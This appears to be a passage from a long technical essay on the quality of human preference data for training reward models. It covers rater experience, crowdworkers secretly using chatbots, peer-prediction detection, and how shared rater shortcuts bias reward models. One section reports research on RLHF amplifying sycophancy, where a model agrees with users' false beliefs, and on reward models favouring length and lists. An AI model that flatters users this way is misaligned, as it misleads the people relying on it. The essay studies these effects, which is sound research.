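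The Setswana students gained experience during their project, but no newcomers labelled the later batches alongside them, so the effect of experience can't be separated from the effects of deadlines or harder material. As with the regression, newcomers and veterans should judge the same pairs in the same weeks, and both groups should also get hidden repeats.

Each group would need about 290 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% agreement. Fifteen raters with 20 repeats each would be enough if every rater in a group were equally consistent, but raters almost certainly vary, so each group would need more of them. Selection could still explain a difference, so the collector should start the repeats in each rater's first week and check whether those who stayed were already more consistent than those who quit.

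## Detecting raters who hand the task to AI

A rater who gives every pair to a chatbot and submits its choice could pass all the tests described so far. A good chatbot would detect the wrong amount of water in the rice example, usually make the same choice on a hidden repeat, and pass most attention checks. Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI's projects have lost work for using AI, but no company seems to have published how often its raters use it.

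If a rater let a chatbot choose, the dataset would record the chatbot's choice as a human preference. Some developers use AI labels on purpose, as Skywork did for its "silver" set, but they know which labels those are. A collector who doesn't know may pay human rates to train a reward model on an existing chatbot's choices.

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices also make a rater pool less varied than it looks. Suppose 40 raters each label an equal share of a dataset, and eight of them copy the same chatbot. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same pair, those eight are equivalent to one rater who supplied a fifth of the labels, and the effective number of raters falls from 40 to about 17.

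### How common AI use is

The most widely repeated estimate, that 33–46% of crowdworkers use AI, comes from 46 short texts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and ran it on the workers' summaries. It marked 21 of the 46 (46%) as AI-written at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%. The range therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff. With sampling error included, the figure could be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

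Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar rate on Prolific a few weeks later, where about a third of 168 participants seemed to have used AI for the same kind of summary (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second experiment, asking people directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy, cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. The strictest signs, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 31 people, and only 11 of them admitted using AI.

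Self-reports therefore probably understate AI use, but they can also make it seem more frequent than it is. Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, and 34% said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. Most of those who had used it did so only sometimes. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% of participants used it very frequently.

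More recent studies of single surveys on Prolific give lower figures. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants and found that about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked mainly for people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

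All these studies looked for AI use in written answers, and people may behave differently when they only have to click. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether the people they flagged had also used AI for the multiple-choice questions. Current chatbots answered a multiple-choice comprehension check correctly, but only 67% of the flagged people passed it, compared with 91% of the others. Some of the flagged people may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If raters do the same when a project asks for a choice and a written reason, the choice could be a guess that a chatbot then justified.

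The best evidence comes from people's chatbot histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the two sets of records by time and had a language model judge whether each conversation that overlapped with a study had helped with it. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Two-thirds of the participants in a dataset can therefore be AI users even when 99% of the submissions are human.

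About half of the assisted submissions involved AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so people sometimes ask a chatbot what to click. Slightly more than half involved help with something subjective, such as an attitude or a preference. Sehgal and colleagues don't give a separate rate for comparisons between two responses. They also saw only ChatGPT use, while three-quarters of the participants used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average person on Prolific.

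The rate could well be higher in preference work. Assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, and comparing long technical responses often does both. Just 5% of the people made 64% of the assisted submissions. In a pool of 40 raters, two heavy users could hand 5% of the labels to AI even if nobody else used it. Rejection is unlikely to stop them, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

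Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked the people who collect such data. Of the 155 researchers in their survey, 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. This is a share of researchers, so one suspicious answer in a thousand would be enough to count. Researchers worried about the problem were probably also more likely to respond. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

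### Prolific's figure for AI agents

Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reported a much lower figure in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), though his company has an interest in the answer. He wrote that a comparison of 5,200 participants found agents, meaning software that completes a whole survey without a person, in at most 1% of responses on every type of platform except Mechanical Turk. Because of that definition, the figure provides almost no evidence about raters who ask a chatbot for help.

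Prolific promises refunds to researchers who find an AI agent among its participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific also built the detection tool, paid for the study and employed two of the study's authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys convincingly, objected that outsiders can't test the tool.

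In Prolific's own trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. A trial of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be enough to produce every detection outside Mechanical Turk. The low detection rate there is therefore believable as an upper limit on the use of the kinds of agent in the trial, but it may not hold for agents designed to avoid detection.

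### Tenure and AI use

No study appears to have tested whether raters use AI more as they gain experience. The little evidence from survey participants suggests, if anything, that experienced participants use it less. Zulkey reports that people newer to Prolific were more likely to say they had used AI for writing. But these are self-reports, and someone with years of approved work has more to lose by admitting AI use.

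Sehgal and colleagues found no link between AI use and the number of studies a person completed per day. That number measures how busy people are but not how long they have been on the platform. General ChatGPT use was a much better predictor, with each increase of one standard deviation roughly doubling the odds that a submission was AI-assisted. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues also found more AI use among people who often used ChatGPT in daily life, and slightly more among younger people. They did not test whether AI use varied with time on the platform.

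*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people were more likely to use outside tools, including chatbots, when they knew that an AI would evaluate their work instead of a person. A company that uses a model to check its raters might therefore encourage the AI use it wants to catch. A registered experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, includes data labelling and randomly varies pay, bonuses and penalties for AI use, but its results are not yet available.

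### When everyone sees the AI's suggestion

Some projects show people an AI's answer and ask them to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 people from Prolific. Participants read excerpts from community conversations, many of them about COVID-19 vaccination, and marked the themes in each one. Some worked alone, while others saw themes that a language model had suggested.

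Without suggestions, a majority of five participants chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the majority chose 81–87%, and telling participants that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. One theme, about basing decisions on data, was applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Participants took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were.

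The suggestions also made the results look more reliable. All five participants agreed with GPT-4's themes far more often, and GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced. A reward model's score could be inflated in the same way if a developer tested it on choices that raters had copied from a similar model. Using a mixture of chatbots might not restore variety, because GPT-4 and Llama, a model from another company, matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unassisted participants (0.47 and 0.44).

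Participants in this experiment were shown AI suggestions openly, and everyone in a group saw suggestions from the same model. Raters who use AI secretly decide when to ask and which chatbot to use, and they may submit its answer without reading the responses. The experiment can't show how common or harmful secret use is, but it suggests that a rater who only wants a second opinion may end up submitting the chatbot's opinion. Participants also labeled themes, and AI might influence raters more or less when they choose between two responses.

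### Scoring choices without an answer key

The usual signs of AI use are hard to apply to a choice between A and B. The researchers in the 2026 survey mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast completion, but a click leaves no writing to examine, and the people Xu and Malkin flagged were no faster than the others. Frequent switching between browser tabs was a weak sign even in their survey, and raters who check facts have to leave the page anyway.

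Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead look for agreement between raters that a chatbot's answers can't explain. Their method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with those of their peers. For a simple choice between A and B, it works like this:

1. The collector has a chatbot judge the same pairs as the raters, then sorts the pairs into those where it chose A and those where it chose B.
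2. Within one group, the method takes a pair that a rater has judged and picks another rater who judged it too. The first rater gains a point if the two made the same choice.
3. It then compares the first rater's choice with the second rater's choice on a different pair from the same group. The first rater loses a point if those two choices match.
4. The rater's score is the average over many such draws, with each group weighted by its share of the pairs.

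In symbols, where $Z$ is the chatbot's choice, the expected score is

$$S = \sum_{k \in \{A,B\}} P(Z=k)\,\big[P(\text{match on same pair} \mid Z=k) - P(\text{match on different pairs} \mid Z=k)\big]$$

The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the particular pair. Suppose the chatbot chose A in 100 pairs, A is better in 60 of them and B in 40, and careful raters pick the better response 90% of the time. The table shows how different raters would score against a careful peer.

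| Rater | Match on same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 82% | 51% | 0.31 |
| Copies the same chatbot | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies a different chatbot | 64% | 53% | 0.12 |

Two raters who both copied the collector's chatbot would match on every pair, so a simple count of agreement would rank them as excellent. But they would also match on every *different* pair in the group, and their score would still be zero. (The last row assumes that the other chatbot chooses A in 80% of the pairs where A is better and in half of the rest.)

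Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref's comparisons. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method scored a randomly chosen real rater higher than a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of four older methods. The older methods also did worse than guessing in some trials.

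This score is useful for judging a whole dataset but too inaccurate for dismissing individual raters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 raters copy a chatbot, and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would catch about 38 of the 50 raters who copy and wrongly flag about 220 of the 950 honest ones.

The simulated cheaters were also easier to detect than many real ones would be, because they copied GPT-4 on every pair. A rater who reads carefully but copies on a tenth of the pairs would score 0.28 instead of 0.31, a difference that could easily be obscured by random variation when each rater judges only about 180 pairs. The method's guarantees are even weaker for a rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The method also needs at least two raters per pair, while many projects pay for only one.

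In the researchers' tests, the method separated people from AI reliably only when the collector used the same model as the cheaters. A collector who doesn't know which model they used can repeat the calculation with several models and keep each rater's lowest score. If every cheater uses a different chatbot, or there are very few cheaters, the older methods may work better.

The method also treats human judgment as the standard, so it rewards anything that raters share and the chatbot lacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could go wrong once models judge much better than people, and the strongest model they tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Raters who all used the same shortcut would also be rewarded. Suppose they always chose the longer response, and that this was A in half of the pairs in each group. Their answers would always match on the same pair but only half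 the time across different pairs, so each rater would score 0.5, well above the 0.31 for careful readers.

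## Estimating what a shared habit does to the reward model

Raters who all use the same shortcut would score well under peer prediction, so a collector needs another way to judge how much harm the shortcut could do. The collector can add the shortcut to the Bradley–Terry model and calculate what a reward model would learn from the raters' choices. The main example uses assumed values because the strength of raters' habits is unknown.

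### Adding a shortcut to the Bradley–Terry model

In the standard model, a rater's choice depends only on how much better one response is than the other. For a habituated rater, the shortcut adds a second term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta h)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is A's advantage in quality, and $\Delta h$ is the difference between the responses in the feature the shortcut favours, such as length. The coefficient $b$ is the strength of the habit, which is zero for a rater without it. The term $b\,\Delta h$ is therefore how much the shortcut shifts the rater's preference toward A, or away from A if the product is negative.

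Suppose A is short and correct, while B is longer and slightly worse, with $\Delta q = 0.5$ and $b\,\Delta h = -1$. Raters without the habit choose A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Habituated raters choose it with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. If habituated raters supply 70% of the labels, A's share of the choices is

$$0.7 \times 0.378 + 0.3 \times 0.622 \approx 0.451$$

Raters therefore choose A, the better response, only 45% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score A 0.20 below B, although A's true advantage is 0.5.

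The 70% is a share of labels, not of raters. In the earlier example, 5 of 40 raters supplied 80% of the dataset, so a habit found only in those five would reverse the result.

The score gap is roughly the difference in quality minus the habituated share times the pull, here 0.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.2. This estimate is close as long as the pull isn't much larger than 1. It also lets a collector use the average pull across all raters, without knowing which of them are habituated.

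An experiment that reverses the suspected feature can measure that average. In *JudgmentBench*, the researchers reversed which output was longer. The lawyers' choices before and after the reversal imply a quality difference of about 0.30 and an average pull toward length of about 0.56, both in log-odds. The 0.7 in the example is therefore not extreme, although the estimate is rough and there is no evidence that these lawyers learned to favour length by rating.

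Adding raters would not correct the error. The table shows how often A would win a majority vote when 70% of raters use the shortcut and when the same 70% guess at random instead.

| Raters judging the pair | A wins if 70% guess | A wins if 70% follow the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 45% |
| 5 | 57% | 41% |
| 101 | 77% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 0.1% |

When careless raters guess at random, their votes cancel out, and the careful minority decides the result. But if they share a shortcut that favors the wrong response, each extra rater makes a wrong majority more likely. Few projects collect more than five judgments on a pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, which has much the same effect as adding raters.

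### Why agreement can hide the habit

A shortcut can even make raters look better. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, and the quality difference is always 0.5. A pool in which 70% of raters habitually favor longer responses chooses the better response 76% of the time when it is the longer one and 45% of the time when it is the shorter one. Its overall accuracy is 70%, compared with 62% for a pool without the habit. Two raters from the habituated pool also agree on 61% of pairs instead of 53%.

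A collector who looked only at these averages would prefer the habituated pool. The damage is in the 20% of pairs where length misleads, and the collector would see it only by examining those pairs separately.

Filtering by agreement would then remove the wrong people. Habituated raters in this pool agree with a randomly chosen colleague on 63% of pairs, while the other raters do so on 55%. If everyone judges 1,000 pairs, a gap that large will seldom disappear by chance, so a company that drops the 30% of raters who agree least will lose almost exactly those without the habit. In the pairs where length is misleading, the share of correct choices falls from 45% to 38%, and the learned score gap goes from −0.2 to −0.5.

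Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, which is whether the result is right. This company has confused the two. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They conclude that agreement is one useful sign of reliability, but that raters can agree while applying the same flawed assumptions or misreading the instructions in the same way. They also note that agreement may mean little when the task asks for a preference, since two careful people can want different things.

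Paying raters to agree could make a shared shortcut more attractive. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem with students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, but judging its argument takes work. If everyone grades by those features, their grades will match and they will earn the reward with less effort. The researchers proved that no general payment rule based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading always earns the most.

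Their solution is to have a trusted evaluator grade a random sample. Students earn a reward for agreeing with that evaluator on the sample and a fixed amount for everything else. For the payment rules they examined, this scheme needed fewer trusted grades than a more complex one that also compared students with one another. The proof is about incentives and doesn't show how often real raters behave this way. The trusted evaluator must also be free of the habit, which a company can't assume if it promotes its most experienced raters to review the others.

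### What random wrong labels do

Wu tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, chosen at random, and left the test pairs unchanged. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

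The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. Wu estimated that the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell only slightly at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only when half the labels were wrong.

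The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose 73% of raters prefer response A, which gives a score gap of 1.0. Swapping a random 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 64% and the gap to 0.57, but accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on which response is ahead. Random swaps move every pair closer to an even split, but they don't reverse the majority preference unless more than half the labels are swapped.

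Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, targeting pairs by their margin. Most of the signal survived when the swapped pairs had the largest margins, but both models lost nearly all of it when the swapped pairs were the closest. Wu argues that close pairs disproportionately influence what a reward model learns. The result is somewhat surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair should also cause a large correction. The experiment would be worth repeating on larger models.

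If it holds, it is worrying, because shortcuts reverse close pairs most easily. In the example above, a pull of 1 reversed a quality difference of 0.5. With a quality difference of 2.0, the same pool would still choose the better response 78% of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, a method called best-of-N. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each corrupted reward model to select the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then scored the selected responses with the model trained on the original labels. The responses selected by that model scored 0.335 higher than a random response. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and was close to zero with half the labels swapped.

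The uncorrupted model scored its own choices, so the 0.335 probably overstates how much better they were. The original labels were also imperfect, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. The comparison still shows that errors that lower accuracy by a few points can make selection noticeably worse.

Every corrupted model also gave a higher top score as the number of candidates grew. That is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that the responses are improving.

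Random errors may not be harmless on average. With no labels swapped, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. With half swapped, the responses' scores were almost identical, but their ranking followed length more closely than before (a rank correlation of 0.39). Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead, so selecting with a reward model trained on noise might still favour long responses.

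These experiments do not simulate habituation. Wu chose which pairs to swap at random or by their margins, so the swaps were not designed to favour any feature such as length. Habituated raters would make fewer errors where the shortcut is right and many more where it is wrong.

### Errors that all point one way

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to simulating a shared habit. They started with comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing a list. Then they added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same response without the list. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in whether the response had a list.

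Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Doubling the added pairs from there raised it only to 79.5%. The effect was larger for bold text, where added pairs making up 0.7% of the data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

A habit in 0.7% of labels would not necessarily have the same effect in an ordinary dataset. The researchers had removed all other evidence about lists, so a few hundred unanimous pairs could determine how the reward model treated them. Real data contain many pairs in which only one response has a list, and raters disagree about them. A collector should therefore work out how many of the labels on those pairs come from habituated raters. A habit that affects a tiny share of all labels could still determine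 how the reward model treats a rare feature, such as a refusal or a table.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) offers weaker evidence of the same contrast. It describes a system that learns to combine the scores of several AI judges, and tests it with simulated faults in the human ratings. The system's predictions still explained over half of the variation in ratings when 30% of the ratings contained random noise, but less than 40% when half the ratings were consistently too high or too low, or used too little of the scale. These results aren't directly comparable because the amounts of contamination differ. Ratings that are uniformly too high would also do no harm in a comparison, because a rater who adds two points to both responses still prefers the same one.

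### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model can exaggerate a preference before anyone uses it to train a chatbot. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the padded response in about a third of pairs, while AI models preferred it in about 60%. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The people in the experiment had not labelled the reward model's training data, so part of the difference could be that they and the original labellers had different tastes. For lists and other structure, the models' preference was about as strong as people's.

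The final stage of training then favours responses with higher scores. The next table applies the opening section's formula, with reward weighted at 10, to a language model that is initially equally likely to give response A or B.

| Raters | Choose A | Score gap | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without the habit | 62% | +0.50 | 99% |
| 70% guess | 54% | +0.15 | 81% |
| 70% follow the shortcut | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

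Guessing weakens the training signal, but the signal still favors the better response. With the shared shortcut, 55% of labels favor the worse response, and worse responses then make up 88% of the language model's output.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition for this kind of growth. They divide a model's possible responses into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share that agree before training, and $\beta$ the weight on reward. The change in that share is

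$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}\big]\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the responses. Agreement grows only if the agreeing responses have the higher average of $e^{\beta r}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the language model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of response. With the score gap of −0.20 from the table, a language model that gave the worse response 1% of the time before training would give it about 7% of the time afterwards.

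When the weight on reward is small, the condition depends on which group has the higher average reward. With a larger weight, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. The corrections average only 0.5, so light training makes agreement slightly more common. But with a weight of 1, the corrections that score 5 become so much more common that agreement falls from 50% of responses to about 15%. More optimisation therefore doesn't always enlarge a bias, and the average reward gap alone isn't enough to predict the effect of strong training.

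To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

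This supports the theory's prediction about direction, but it doesn't show that raters caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues told a language model to write one set of responses to be supportive and the other to be accurate, so the reward models may have been reacting to tone. They did not compare reward models trained on data from raters with different habits or experience.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues traced the effect of preference pairs with a known bias toward lists and bold text through to a trained language model. Training made both more common, and the increase was greater when the language model kept generating new responses for the reward model to score. The researchers suggest that adding a list is an easier way to earn reward than improving the content. Lists and bold text also became more common with a baseline reward model whose training data contained neither, so the biased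 pairs do not explain the whole increase.

### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Raters' working conditions could also produce a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

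Their calculation uses illustrative starting values and follows the same logic as the shortcut example. If 20% of judgments come from raters in a stressed state, and stress makes a validating response 15 percentage points more likely to win, its overall win rate rises by 3 points. For two otherwise evenly matched responses, the reward model would score the validating one 0.12 higher. With reward weighted at 10, training would raise the validating response from 50% to about 77% of outputs.

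The paper also notes that the 3-point shift is the same whether raters become stressed independently or all at once, contrary to a common assumption about correlated errors. Correlation only changes how precisely anyone can estimate the shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This loss of information is separate from the one that occurs when a few people supply most of the labels, and a project could have both.

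The paper predicts that a rater's preference for validating responses increases with total exposure to distressing content. Only companies have the records to test this. Even with them, stress and habituation would be hard to tell apart, because both could increase with time on the job. Breaks might help separate the two, since a stressed rater's choices should return toward their earlier pattern after enough rest, while a learned rule would probably last longer.

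Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. It would use 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, ordinary facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how quickly and how strongly each model validates the user. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model. It could show whether the measurements work, but it couldn't link any result to the condition of human raters, because the model's newly collected preference labels came from GPT-4o. A warm tone may also be a company's deliberate choice rather than an effect of its raters' condition.

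Their most practical warning is that testing a reward model can hide a bias its raters share. Developers often test the model on choices they held back from training. If the same raters made those choices, the model will be scored as accurate for reproducing their bias.

### When users share the habit

Calling a shortcut an error assumes that chatbot users don't want the responses it favours. If they do, the reward model has learned a real preference of theirs. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about sycophancy, which they treat as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of the reward model to learn them.

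There is some evidence that paid raters and the public share a taste for longer responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' responses. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Many paid datasets also show a preference for longer responses, but in both cases the longer responses may have been better.

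In the shortcut model, how well the reward model predicts users' choices depends on the difference between the average pull among raters and the average pull among users. In the main example, the raters' average pull toward the longer response was 0.7. If users had the same pull, they would prefer B too, and a reward model that favoured B would predict their choices correctly. If their pull was only 0.3, the score gap that fits their choices would be +0.2, in favour of A, and the reward model would learn the wrong preference from the raters' data.

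Even a perfect match leaves two problems. First, people's initial choice may not reflect what they would want after checking the answer. Those who choose the longer recipe at a glance may regret it when the rice turns out too dry. Second, training can make the model's output much more one-sided than users' preferences. If 55% of users prefer B and 45% prefer A, a model trained with the weights above will give B 88% of the time.

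A collector can test the reply by having a sample of real users judge the same probe pairs as the raters, some at once and others only after trying the answer or seeing which facts are wrong. If experienced raters and users favour the longer response equally often under both conditions, there is little reason to treat the preference as a fault. If users who know about the errors favour it less often, other users' quick choices do little to justify the raters' habit.

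## Recruiting raters and running the collection

Whether a preference for longer responses is a fault depends on what the developer wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three purposes: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the developer's standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under evidence, they supply information the developer lacks, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under authority, they decide on behalf of a public, and their choices count because they represent it.

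### When experience is wanted

The paper explains how each purpose should affect the choice of raters and the checks on their work. It doesn't discuss rating experience, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Purpose | Example | Whom to choose | Is rating experience useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | Yes, while the standard stays the same |
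| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | People who know the subject | Only if it makes them better at checking |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | A representative sample | Mostly no |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | A random, representative group | No, beyond learning to use the tool |

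When raters are hired to apply the developer's rules, the developer wants people who have absorbed those rules over thousands of comparisons. Their experience becomes a problem if they keep applying the old rules after the developer changes them. For factual questions, the main danger is that experienced raters share a shortcut, because a majority vote can't correct the errors it causes.

When raters are meant to represent a public, relying on experienced workers is a problem even if experience never changes anyone's judgment, because experienced workers may be different kinds of people from newcomers. In the first study by Robinson and colleagues, 48% of the standard sample were Democrats, compared with 31% of the newcomers, and 38% were Christians, compared with 54% of the newcomers. The second study found differences in the same directions, with 52% and 44% Democrats and 34% and 51% Christians.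 Neither group was a random sample of Americans, but a rule that admits only experienced workers could clearly change the political and religious makeup of a pool.

Mixing purposes can also undermine a project. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, it shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing with its staff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separate collections for separate questions, so that one group might check facts while another judges tone. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each answer should count. But it avoids ambiguous instructions such as OpenAI's request that InstructGPT raters ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left unclear whose idea of harm to apply. When instructions are unclear, experienced raters may well apply the rules of their last project.

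### Newcomers, veterans or a mixture

Veterans are the safer choice for long or tedious work. Robinson and colleagues think they are more willing to do it and less likely to drop out of studies that last for weeks, although they admit that there is little research on this. Newcomers bring fewer habits from earlier tasks. In the first study, the gap between the two versions of the trolley dilemma was 74 percentage points among newcomers and 48 in the standard sample. In the second study, the gaps were 61 and 48 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two experiments showed no clear difference between the groups in either study.

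For most preference projects, a mixture of new and experienced workers is better, mainly because it lets the collector compare the two groups. Robinson and colleagues suggest reserving 70% of places for workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks and the other 30% for more experienced workers. But the quota has to apply to labels rather than people, because some workers judge many more pairs than others. If 70 newcomers judge 50 pairs each and 30 veterans judge 500 each, the veterans supply 81% of the data.

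An upper limit on completed tasks is simpler. Robinson and colleagues propose excluding workers who have completed 5,000 or more, about 11% of the Mechanical Turk pool, and expect that data would still come in quickly. This rule is crude for preference work because it excludes someone who has transcribed 6,000 receipts but admits someone who has compared 6,000 chatbot responses on another platform. A limit on past comparisons would be more relevant, though the collector would have to rely partly on raters' own reports of their experience.

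A narrower remedy is to exclude only people who have already seen the exact task. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (2014) showed that workers were likely to take part in several related experiments, and that researchers were too eager to exclude participants. It recommended screening people in advance with the platform's own tools. *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples* (Meyers, Walker and colleagues, 2020) still described the available solutions as usually costly and slow, with mixed effectiveness.

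A preference project can avoid most of the drawbacks of exclusion by excluding people only where recognition would spoil the result. Raters who have already seen a gold pair or a probe pair shouldn't get it again as a test, and a trial of new instructions should use people who haven't worked under the old ones. For ordinary pairs, excluding everyone who has seen a similar prompt would shrink the pool for little benefit. The collector should use stored identifiers to decide whom to exclude, since people forget what they have done.

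### Caps and rotation

A cap on labels per person limits the influence of any one rater's habits. If nobody may supply more than a share $c$ of the labels, then

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le c \sum_i p_i = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{1}{c}$$

A cap of 2% per rater guarantees at least 50 effective raters, however unevenly people work below it. A low median doesn't limit how much the most active raters contribute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, reports a median of 26 conversations per rater, or 67 comparisons, but the most active rater completed 249 conversations.

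Caps on how much each rater works make training more expensive. If each rater needs four paid hours of training, training takes up 29% of paid time when raters then work for 10 hours, but only 4% when they work for 100. A cap also takes income from people who may depend on it and gives them a reason to open a second account. It doesn't help when all the raters have learned the same rule from the instructions.

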